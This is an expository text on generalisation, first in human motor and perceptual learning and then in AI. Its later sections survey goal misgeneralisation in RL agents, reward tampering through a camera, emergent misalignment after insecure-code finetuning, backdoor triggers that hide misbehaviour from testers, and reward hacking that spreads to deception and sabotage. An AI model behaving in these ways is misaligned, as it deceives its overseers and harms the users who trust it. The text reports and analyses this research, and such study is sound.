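Which feature varies also matters. In *Task-Irrelevant Phase but not Contrast Variability Unlocks Generalization in Visual Perceptual Learning*, people practised a visual task while an irrelevant feature of the pattern varied between trials. Their improvement spread to new parts of the visual field when that feature was phase (where the light and dark parts fall) but not when it was contrast. The samples were small, but if the result holds, we can't predict whether adding variety will help learning generalise without knowing which feature varies.

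### Randomised simulations

Engineers can vary a simulation far more than a coach can vary a lesson. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated pictures with random colours, textures, lighting and camera positions. They reasoned that if the simulations varied enough, reality would look like one more variation. The pictures were unrealistic, but the network could locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

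Karl Cobbe and colleagues measured how much variety an agent needs in training. In 2019 they trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels of CoinRun, a game that can generate any number of levels, and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on the new levels than on the old, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. In a later set of 16 games, closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Past a certain point, agents with more levels also did better in training, whereas people usually learn more slowly when practice varies.

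The new levels came from the same generator as the old ones, so these experiments measured ordinary generalisation from a larger sample. Training on more levels does not help an agent distinguish between cues that coincide in every level. In CoinRun, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, so 16,000 levels provided no better evidence than 100 of whether the goal was to reach the coin or to run to the right.

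Levels that separate two goals may also be too rare for training to rule out the wrong one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves this for domain randomisation with a fixed distribution of levels. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the proxy goal and the intended goal call for different behaviour in one level in 1,000. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.001 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.005 of the best possible score, it can stop with this agent.

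The proof shows that such an agent can pass, but not that training will produce one. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents on randomised grid mazes, and some pursued the proxy. A cue labelled "usually" in the cue table can be as bad as one labelled "always" if following it loses the agent too little reward in the exceptions. Randomising more features doesn't help unless it makes those exceptions more common, so some researchers choose the training levels deliberately.

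### Between and beyond the practised values

If training covers so much that it includes the test, it is unclear whether transfer has improved or the test no longer measures transfer. Tobin and colleagues aimed for the second. If the real room counts as one more variation, the network's success there is ordinary generalisation and gives little reason to expect success in a room outside the randomised range. Kerr and Booth's three-foot test is harder to classify, because the distance was new to the varied group but lay between two they had practised.

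The label depends on whether one counts the practised values or the range they span. It can change while the children's throws stay the same, so a change of label can't be evidence that training improved anything. A better comparison fixes the test in advance and measures how close each group's practice came to it.

Average distance is a poor measure of this nearness. Suppose practice loses half its value for each foot between the practised distance and the tested one. At five feet, a group that practised at three gets 25% of the value. A group that split its practice equally between two and four feet gets 12.5% from the first half and 50% from the second, or about 31% on average. Both groups practised an average of two feet from the test, but the varied group does better without any schema. At three feet, the constant group gets 100% and the varied group 50%. Nearness could therefore explain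 a benefit of varied training beyond the practised range, but it makes Kerr and Booth's result harder to explain.

Gorman and Goldstone (2022), in *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice*, raise this problem and try to correct for it. Students used a mouse to launch a ball over a barrier at a target on a screen. In the second of two experiments, a varied group practised from 500 and 800 units away, making 70 throws from each position in random order. Six constant groups each made all 140 throws from one position. The table shows how far, on average, people missed the target from positions they had not practised.

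| Test position | Relation to the varied group's practice | Constant groups | Varied group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Nearer than either position | 99 | 84 |
| 625 | Between the two | 213 | 184 |
| 675 | Between the two | 233 | 206 |
| 900 | Further than either position | 347 | 290 |

The varied group's misses were 11% to 17% smaller, and its advantage was about as large outside its range as inside. It had also done better at the constant group's own position in the first experiment, but in the second that difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Gorman and Goldstone left out about a third of the students, mostly for very poor or half-hearted throwing, so the results describe people who took the task seriously.

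To correct for nearness, the experimenters compared the speed and direction of each practice throw with those of throws that hit the target from each test position. People whose practice throws were closer to the successful ones did better, but the varied group still had an advantage after this correction. The advantage disappeared only when the experimenters allowed the two groups to have different generalisation gradients in the model, with the varied group's falling more slowly. On this account, varied practice teaches people to treat more situations as alike, and no schema is needed. However, the model had an extra parameter, and the experimenters chose its value to fit the same test results the model was meant to explain.

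Other work supports a change in the gradient. In a 2005 study by Ulrike Hahn and colleagues, people who had learned a more variable category extended it further, including beyond its outer edge, and were worse at recognising which items they had seen. In *Anticipated variability increases generalization of predictive learning*, Ram, Grinfeld and Liberman (2024) found that expecting more variability, for example because of instructions, was enough to make people generalise more broadly. Both the poorer recognition and the effect of instructions make sense if how broadly people generalise depends partly on what they expect to encounter next.

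Schema theory, like transposition, is better tested well beyond the practised values, where a rule should keep working. The evidence there conflicts. In 1984 Catalano and Kleiner had people press a button as the last of a row of lights came on. Each constant group practised with the lights running at one speed, either 5, 7, 9 or 11 miles per hour, and a varied group practised at all four. At 1, 3, 13 and 15 miles per hour everyone got worse, but the varied group got worse more slowly. Between them, the constant groups had practised at the same speeds as the varied group, so nearness to the test speeds doesn't easily explain the difference.

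Gorman and Goldstone, in *Impact of Training Variability on Visuomotor Function Learning and Extrapolation*, found the opposite when people had to launch a ball at a wall at a given speed. In their first experiment, with 156 students, a varied group practised three ranges of speed and a constant group practised only the slowest of the three. On slower speeds that neither group had practised, the varied group missed by about 330 units and the constant group by about 224. A second experiment reversed the fast and slow speeds, and the figures were 290 and 229. In a third experiment, where people heard only whether a throw was too hard, too soft or right, the groups were almost equal.

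All 90 of the constant group's practice throws were at the speed nearest to the new ones, compared with 30 of the varied group's. This advantage may be enough to explain the result. Spreading a fixed amount of practice over more values leaves less for each, and performance beyond the trained range may depend on how much practice was near its edge. In an earlier study by van Dam and Ernst, people learned to point to a different place for each of either two or five shapes. The two most extreme shapes were the same for both groups, and the groups did not differ on shapes beyond them.

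The advantage of varied practice has therefore held up better on tests between the practised values than on tests outside their range, and it is least secure at the value the constant group practised. Even the constant groups in the speed experiments did not behave as if they had learned only one speed. In the first experiment, when the target speed rose by 100 units, the constant group threw 71 units faster on average and the varied group 57. People already know from everyday experience that a harder push makes a ball go faster, so the constant group's practice was limited to one speed only during the 90 throws that the experimenters controlled.

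## Trained agents that follow the wrong variable

When two variables coincide in every training level but not afterwards, an agent may keep all its skill but use it to reach the wrong goal.

### The coin experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of this in agents controlled by large neural networks. One demonstration used CoinRun, the game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, so it couldn't do well by memorising a few sequences of jumps.

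For the test, the experimenters moved the coin to a random place within the agent's reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In Wibowo and colleagues' terms, the starting state had changed but the way the agent received rewards had not.

The experimenters then trained other agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Randomising as few as 2% of the levels made the agents do much better in the test, and randomising more helped further. Even the original agent responded slightly to the coin. It missed the coin a little less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated it would if the coin were invisible. They made this comparison because an agent that just runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident.

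In a second experiment, an agent drawn as a mouse learned to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The experimenters also placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. The larger the region, the better the mouse did when the cheese could be anywhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This surprised the experimenters, because going to the exact corner no longer worked every time.

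A third experiment removed location as a clue. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 tests, it went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training didn't distinguish between the two.

### Lost skill, wrong reward and wrong goal

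Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent scores badly in a new situation because it acts capably but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. An agent that gets stuck or falls into a pit in a new level has a different problem, because it has lost some of its skill.

Goal misgeneralisation also differs from training with the wrong reward. DeepMind (2020) compares the wrong-reward case to a student who copies homework to get a good mark, when the mark was supposed to reward learning. DeepMind had collected around 60 examples of artificial systems exploiting such loopholes. In the mathematical model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the designer's real preferences are too complex to write down, and the agent optimises an approximation to them. In such cases the stand-in is part of what the designer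 wrote, whereas in CoinRun the designers rewarded exactly what they wanted and the stand-in appeared only in what the agent learned. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a system can pursue an undesired goal even when its specification is correct.

The child who leaves a bolted door shut once the latch clicks has misgeneralised the goal if her parents had praised her only when the door opened. If they had praised her for the click, their reward was wrong. She behaves the same way in both cases, but her behaviour would earn the reward used in training only in the second.

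| What went wrong | Skill in the new situation | Score there on the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | Lost | Low |
| Wrong reward | Kept | High |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Kept | Low |

To fill in the middle column, someone has to judge whether the agent is still acting capably. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how probable the agent's path through a grid of squares is under two sets of explanations. In the first set, the agent was heading for some particular square. In the second, it was following a fixed rule that reacts only to the kind of square directly in front of it. If the path is more probable under the first set and the score is low, the agent has misgeneralised the goal.

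They tried this on four kinds of path. When the goal had moved and the path led to its old position, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path was goal-directed. It gave about 0.07 for a path of mostly random steps, which imitated a loss of skill. However, they had built these paths themselves, so the method has only sorted clear examples. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments. The method also requires a list of possible goals, which in CoinRun might include both "go to the right" and "go to the tall wall".

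### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked when standard training would allow this kind of failure. Their main example is again a mouse in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.

They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, since any shortest route to one is a shortest route to the other. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one best way of pursuing the proxy scores more than C below the best possible score on the intended goal. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner are C-distinguishing for some value of C. The definitions consider how well pursuing the proxy serves the intended goal, but not the reverse,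 because they are concerned with whether training ever penalises the agent for following the proxy.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing levels with C at 0.5. In use, 90% of the levels are of this kind. Training stops when the agent's average score is within 0.02 of the best possible average.

Suppose a mouse always goes to the corner, and in distinguishing levels it therefore scores more than 0.5 below the best possible. These levels are so rare in training that its average loss is at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance. In use, it loses more than 0.5 in 90% of levels, so its average score is more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 below the best possible.

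Their first theorem generalises this. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their share in use, and ε the tolerance. If α is no greater than ε, some policy passes in training but pursues the proxy perfectly in use, where it falls short by more than βC.

If distinguishing levels made up 4% of training, this mouse could not pass, because it loses more than 0.5 in each one and so would lose more than 0.02 on average. Between 2% and 4%, it might or might not pass, depending on exactly how much it loses in each. Even at 4%, a mouse that goes to the corner in only some of the distinguishing levels could still pass.

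When several policies do well in training, which one the agent learns depends on how easy each is to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy involves simpler features or gives the agent something to aim at more often. In one of their mazes, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys pictured in the corner of the screen, which were the ones it already had.

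### Training where regret is highest

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose fixing this by changing which levels the agent trains on. The agent's *regret* in a level is the best possible score there minus its own. If the best route to the cheese scores 0.9 and a mouse that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner scores 0, the mouse's regret is 0.9. When the cheese is in the corner, the same mouse's regret is zero. An adversary that chooses levels to maximise regret would therefore keep choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse went to the cheese.

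The goal of such training is *minimax expected regret*, which means finding the policy whose average regret is smallest under the worst possible mix of levels. Their second theorem states that a policy within ε of this ideal can fall short by at most ε in use, whatever the mix of levels there. The proof has three steps:

- An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly. Its regret would be zero under any mix, so the ideal is zero.
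- A policy within ε of the ideal therefore has an average regret of at most ε under the worst mix.
- The mix of levels in use can't be worse than the worst one, so the policy's regret there is also at most ε.

In the example, the shortfall can be at most 0.02, whereas ordinary training allowed more than 0.45. The corner-seeking mouse can't pass, because the adversary would give it only distinguishing levels and its regret would exceed 0.5.

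Real training only approximates this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomisation, which draws levels from a fixed mix, with two methods that prioritise levels where regret seems high. One stores these levels and reuses them. The other, ACCEL, also creates similar levels by making small random changes to the stored ones. The table shows roughly what share of the mix had to be distinguishing levels before agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the intended goal.

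| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. The regret-based methods mostly needed less. In the first task, all of them succeeded when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. ACCEL did well in all three tasks even with one distinguishing level in 100,000, but only if a separate program calculated the best possible score in each level.

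Without that program, a method has to estimate the best possible score from the highest score the agent has achieved in the level. Suppose a maze has three chests, and the agent spends so long collecting keys that it has never opened more than one. If it now usually opens one, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is two chests, so the method moves on to other levels. In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation.

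The adversary must also be able to find distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so it could only multiply the distinguishing levels it happened to draw. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed changes that moved the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the original mix contained no distinguishing levels.

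A more serious limitation is that the reward must be correct in exactly the levels that separate the two goals. The paper acknowledges this and adds that a reward function may well be wrong in such unusual cases. Suppose a robot learns to open doors, and its reward comes from a sensor in the latch. At a bolted door the latch still clicks, so the robot receives full reward and its measured regret is zero. An adversary looking for high regret would have no reason to choose bolted doors, so the method would miss the cases its designers needed to see.

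### The world and the signal

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent can never tell from its experience whether a reward was information about something in the world or was itself what mattered. This problem would remain even if the latch sensor worked perfectly in training.

Their example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. On the *distal model*, the reward is the number on the box. On the *proximal model*, it is the number the camera reads. The two models agree as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. To test which model is right, the agent could hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If the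 box shows 0.3, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.3 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent will receive 1, because its reward comes through the camera.

This is a probe test the agent runs on its own reward, and only one result is possible. An agent that plans far ahead would also have good reason to run it. Suppose it normally earns 0.6 per step and has 1,000 steps left. If it uses one step to try the paper and the distal model is true, it loses at most 0.6. If the proximal model is true, it gains an extra 0.4 per step, or 400 in total. The test is worth running if the agent gives the proximal model a probability above about 0.15%.

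Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent has to plan in an unknown environment, come up with possible goals at least as well as a person would, and look for information when it is unsure. It must also lose little by running the test, and it must not start with a strong bias towards the distal model. In the calculation above, an agent that gave the proximal model a probability of 0.1% would leave the camera alone.

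In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner challenged a more basic assumption. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it in training, but the resulting agent doesn't necessarily seek reward. The CoinRun agent supports his argument, since it ran past the coin, the only source of reward in the level. Similarly, a person may refuse a drug that they know would feel better than anything they have experienced, because it would change what they care about.

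Cohen answers that the argument concerns much more advanced agents. To do well in many unfamiliar tasks, such an agent would have to consider several accounts of what its past rewards meant rather than be certain of one. That seems plausible for an agent that constantly receives new kinds of task, but less so for a specialised one. Cohen accepts that an advanced chess-playing agent would probably be an exception, since it could be sure that reward depends on winning at chess.

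The test with the paper is also not decisive for every agent. If the agent is trying to predict the numbers it will receive, a 1 from the paper refutes the distal model. But if it is trying to improve the state of the world and treats the numbers as evidence about that state, it can dismiss the 1 as a false reading, just as someone who holds a match to a thermometer doesn't conclude that the room has become warmer. Cohen and colleagues are right that no observation could refute the proximal model for an agent that is trying to predict the numbers, but they partly assume that training produces agents of this kind.

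The claimed consequences of tampering are even more disputed. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, argues that an agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people, and would therefore compete with us for all of it. One objection is that an agent might settle for a camera that is safe enough. The article's argument holds only if the agent continues to value even tiny increases in the probability of keeping its reward.

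### Two distinctions that cross

The corner in the maze and the camera's reading are both stand-ins for what the designer wanted, but they differ in Heider and Brunswik's terms, which separate proximal variables from distal ones. The camera's reading is proximal because it is at the boundary of the agent. The corner is distal because it is out in the maze, and the mouse can find it only through what appears on its screen, just as it would find the cheese. Whether a variable is a proxy or the intended goal therefore doesn't determine whether it is proximal or distal.

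| | Distal | Proximal |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | The cheese in the maze | A thermometer's reading, for an engineer testing the thermometer |
| Proxy goal | The corner of the maze | The number the camera sees |

An agent that kept the room at 20 degrees while the reading drifted would have learned the wrong goal for the engineer in the top right-hand cell, even though it followed a distal variable, the room's temperature.

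A mouse that goes to the corner through thousands of mazes with different walls would do well on the kind of place test that experimenters gave to rats, since it reaches the same destination by different movements. Passing would show distal focus on the corner, but the designer wanted distal focus on the cheese. Moving the cheese out of the corner separates the two destinations, and a rat experimenter would have had little reason to call either of them wrong.

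The mouse might have learned to move up and to the right wherever it could, rather than to reach a destination, much as a rat in a plus maze might learn to head west. Langosco and colleagues checked the same possibility in CoinRun by letting the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. If it had learned to go to the wall, it should have stopped there or turned back. It went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. "Move right" therefore describes the agent better than "go to the wall", though either rule would have produced the same behaviour in every training level.

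This partly answers the question of which similarity the agent used. A person would see a level with the coin in the middle as similar to the training levels because it has the same coin, and getting the coin is the point of the game. The agent relied on a different similarity, which was that all the levels had a left and a right. Both similarities were real, and the training reward gave the agent no reason to prefer the first.

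### Narrow training with broad effects

The similarity is harder to identify in one case involving language models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, on 6,000 programming requests and replies. Each reply contained code with a security flaw and didn't warn the user. None of the examples mentioned ethics, politics or AI.

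The experimenters then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of eight questions, it gave answers hostile or harmful to people about 20% of the time. In some it said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never did this on the same questions. Betley and colleagues call the effect *emergent misalignment*. It was weaker in most of the other models they tried.

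Two comparisons help to show what carried over. A model trained on secure code gave no such answers, so further training on programming was not enough to produce them. Another model was trained on replies with the same insecure code, but to users who had asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. It didn't become broadly misaligned either, so the code itself can't be what connected the original training to the later questions. The difference was whether writing the code amounted to harming someone who trusted the model.

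Surface features also mattered. Another model learned to continue lists of numbers with ones that have ugly associations, such as 666. It gave misaligned answers mainly when the experimenters requested answers in a format like that of the training examples. Another gave insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. It also gave misaligned answers to other questions almost only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found very little wrong with it.

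Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) found the same effect without training on code. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports, and the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions as much as 40% of the time. They later found that to confine a model's bad advice to medicine, they had to penalise changes to its behaviour on other subjects. Learning to give bad advice in general fitted the training examples with smaller changes to the model, so it may be easier than learning to give bad advice only about medicine.

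Emergent misalignment differs from the coin experiment because the model was trained on bad behaviour, in the form of insecure code, whereas the CoinRun designers rewarded what they wanted. The surprise was how far the bad behaviour spread. That spread doesn't show that the model acquired a goal, since a model that gives a hostile answer one time in five may be inconsistently imitating a kind of character.

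Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) linked this to wrong rewards by training a model on programming tasks where it could pass the tests by cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work in other settings. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider effects largely disappeared. As with the code for the security class, the same act generalised differently depending on whether the context presented it as acceptable.

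### What internal evidence adds

The CoinRun agent's behaviour supports "move right" over "go to the wall", but only one part of the system produced that behaviour. The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses the movements, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from the present position. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training but are not used once training is over and the agent is in use.

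Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 pictures from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the agent ran through the wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached it and then fell. The critic had therefore learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, so no single description of what was learned fits the whole system. Watching the agent run could not have revealed what the critic had learned. Similarly, an injection on day 16 revealed that Packard and McGaugh's rats still knew a place they no longer went to.

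Evidence from inside an agent can be ambiguous too. The experimenters also mapped which parts of each picture most influenced the critic's estimate. The wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the coin, the enemies and the saws sometimes stood out too, and it was often unclear whether a highlighted object raised or lowered the estimate. These maps alone would not have settled whether the coin mattered. Comparing the estimates for pictures with and without the coin was more informative, because it changed one thing at a time.

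Researchers have gone further with emergent misalignment by changing a model's internal activity and observing the effect on its answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI broke down GPT-4o's activity into many features. One became more active in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model improved the answers. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found something similar in smaller models. Removing a pattern of activity identified in one misaligned model greatly reduced misaligned answers in others, even though those models had trained on different bad advice.

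These results suggest that the model may have treated insecure code and hostile answers as similar because the same kind of character would produce both. The model's behaviour had already suggested this, since the code for the security class had no such effect. The internal evidence adds that the connection depends on something in the model that researchers can measure and alter. This may allow them to detect the change before anyone asks a question that reveals it. The obvious use is checking models for hidden triggers, although a feature that is active only when the trigger is present would be no easier to find.

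Wang and colleagues called their feature "toxic persona" to describe what it responds to, but other descriptions might fit the same texts. Quotations from villains tend to be hostile, but also fictional, dramatic and written in the first person. To find out which of these properties the feature responds to, researchers need texts that have some of them without the others, such as a polite villain's speech or a hostile instruction manual.
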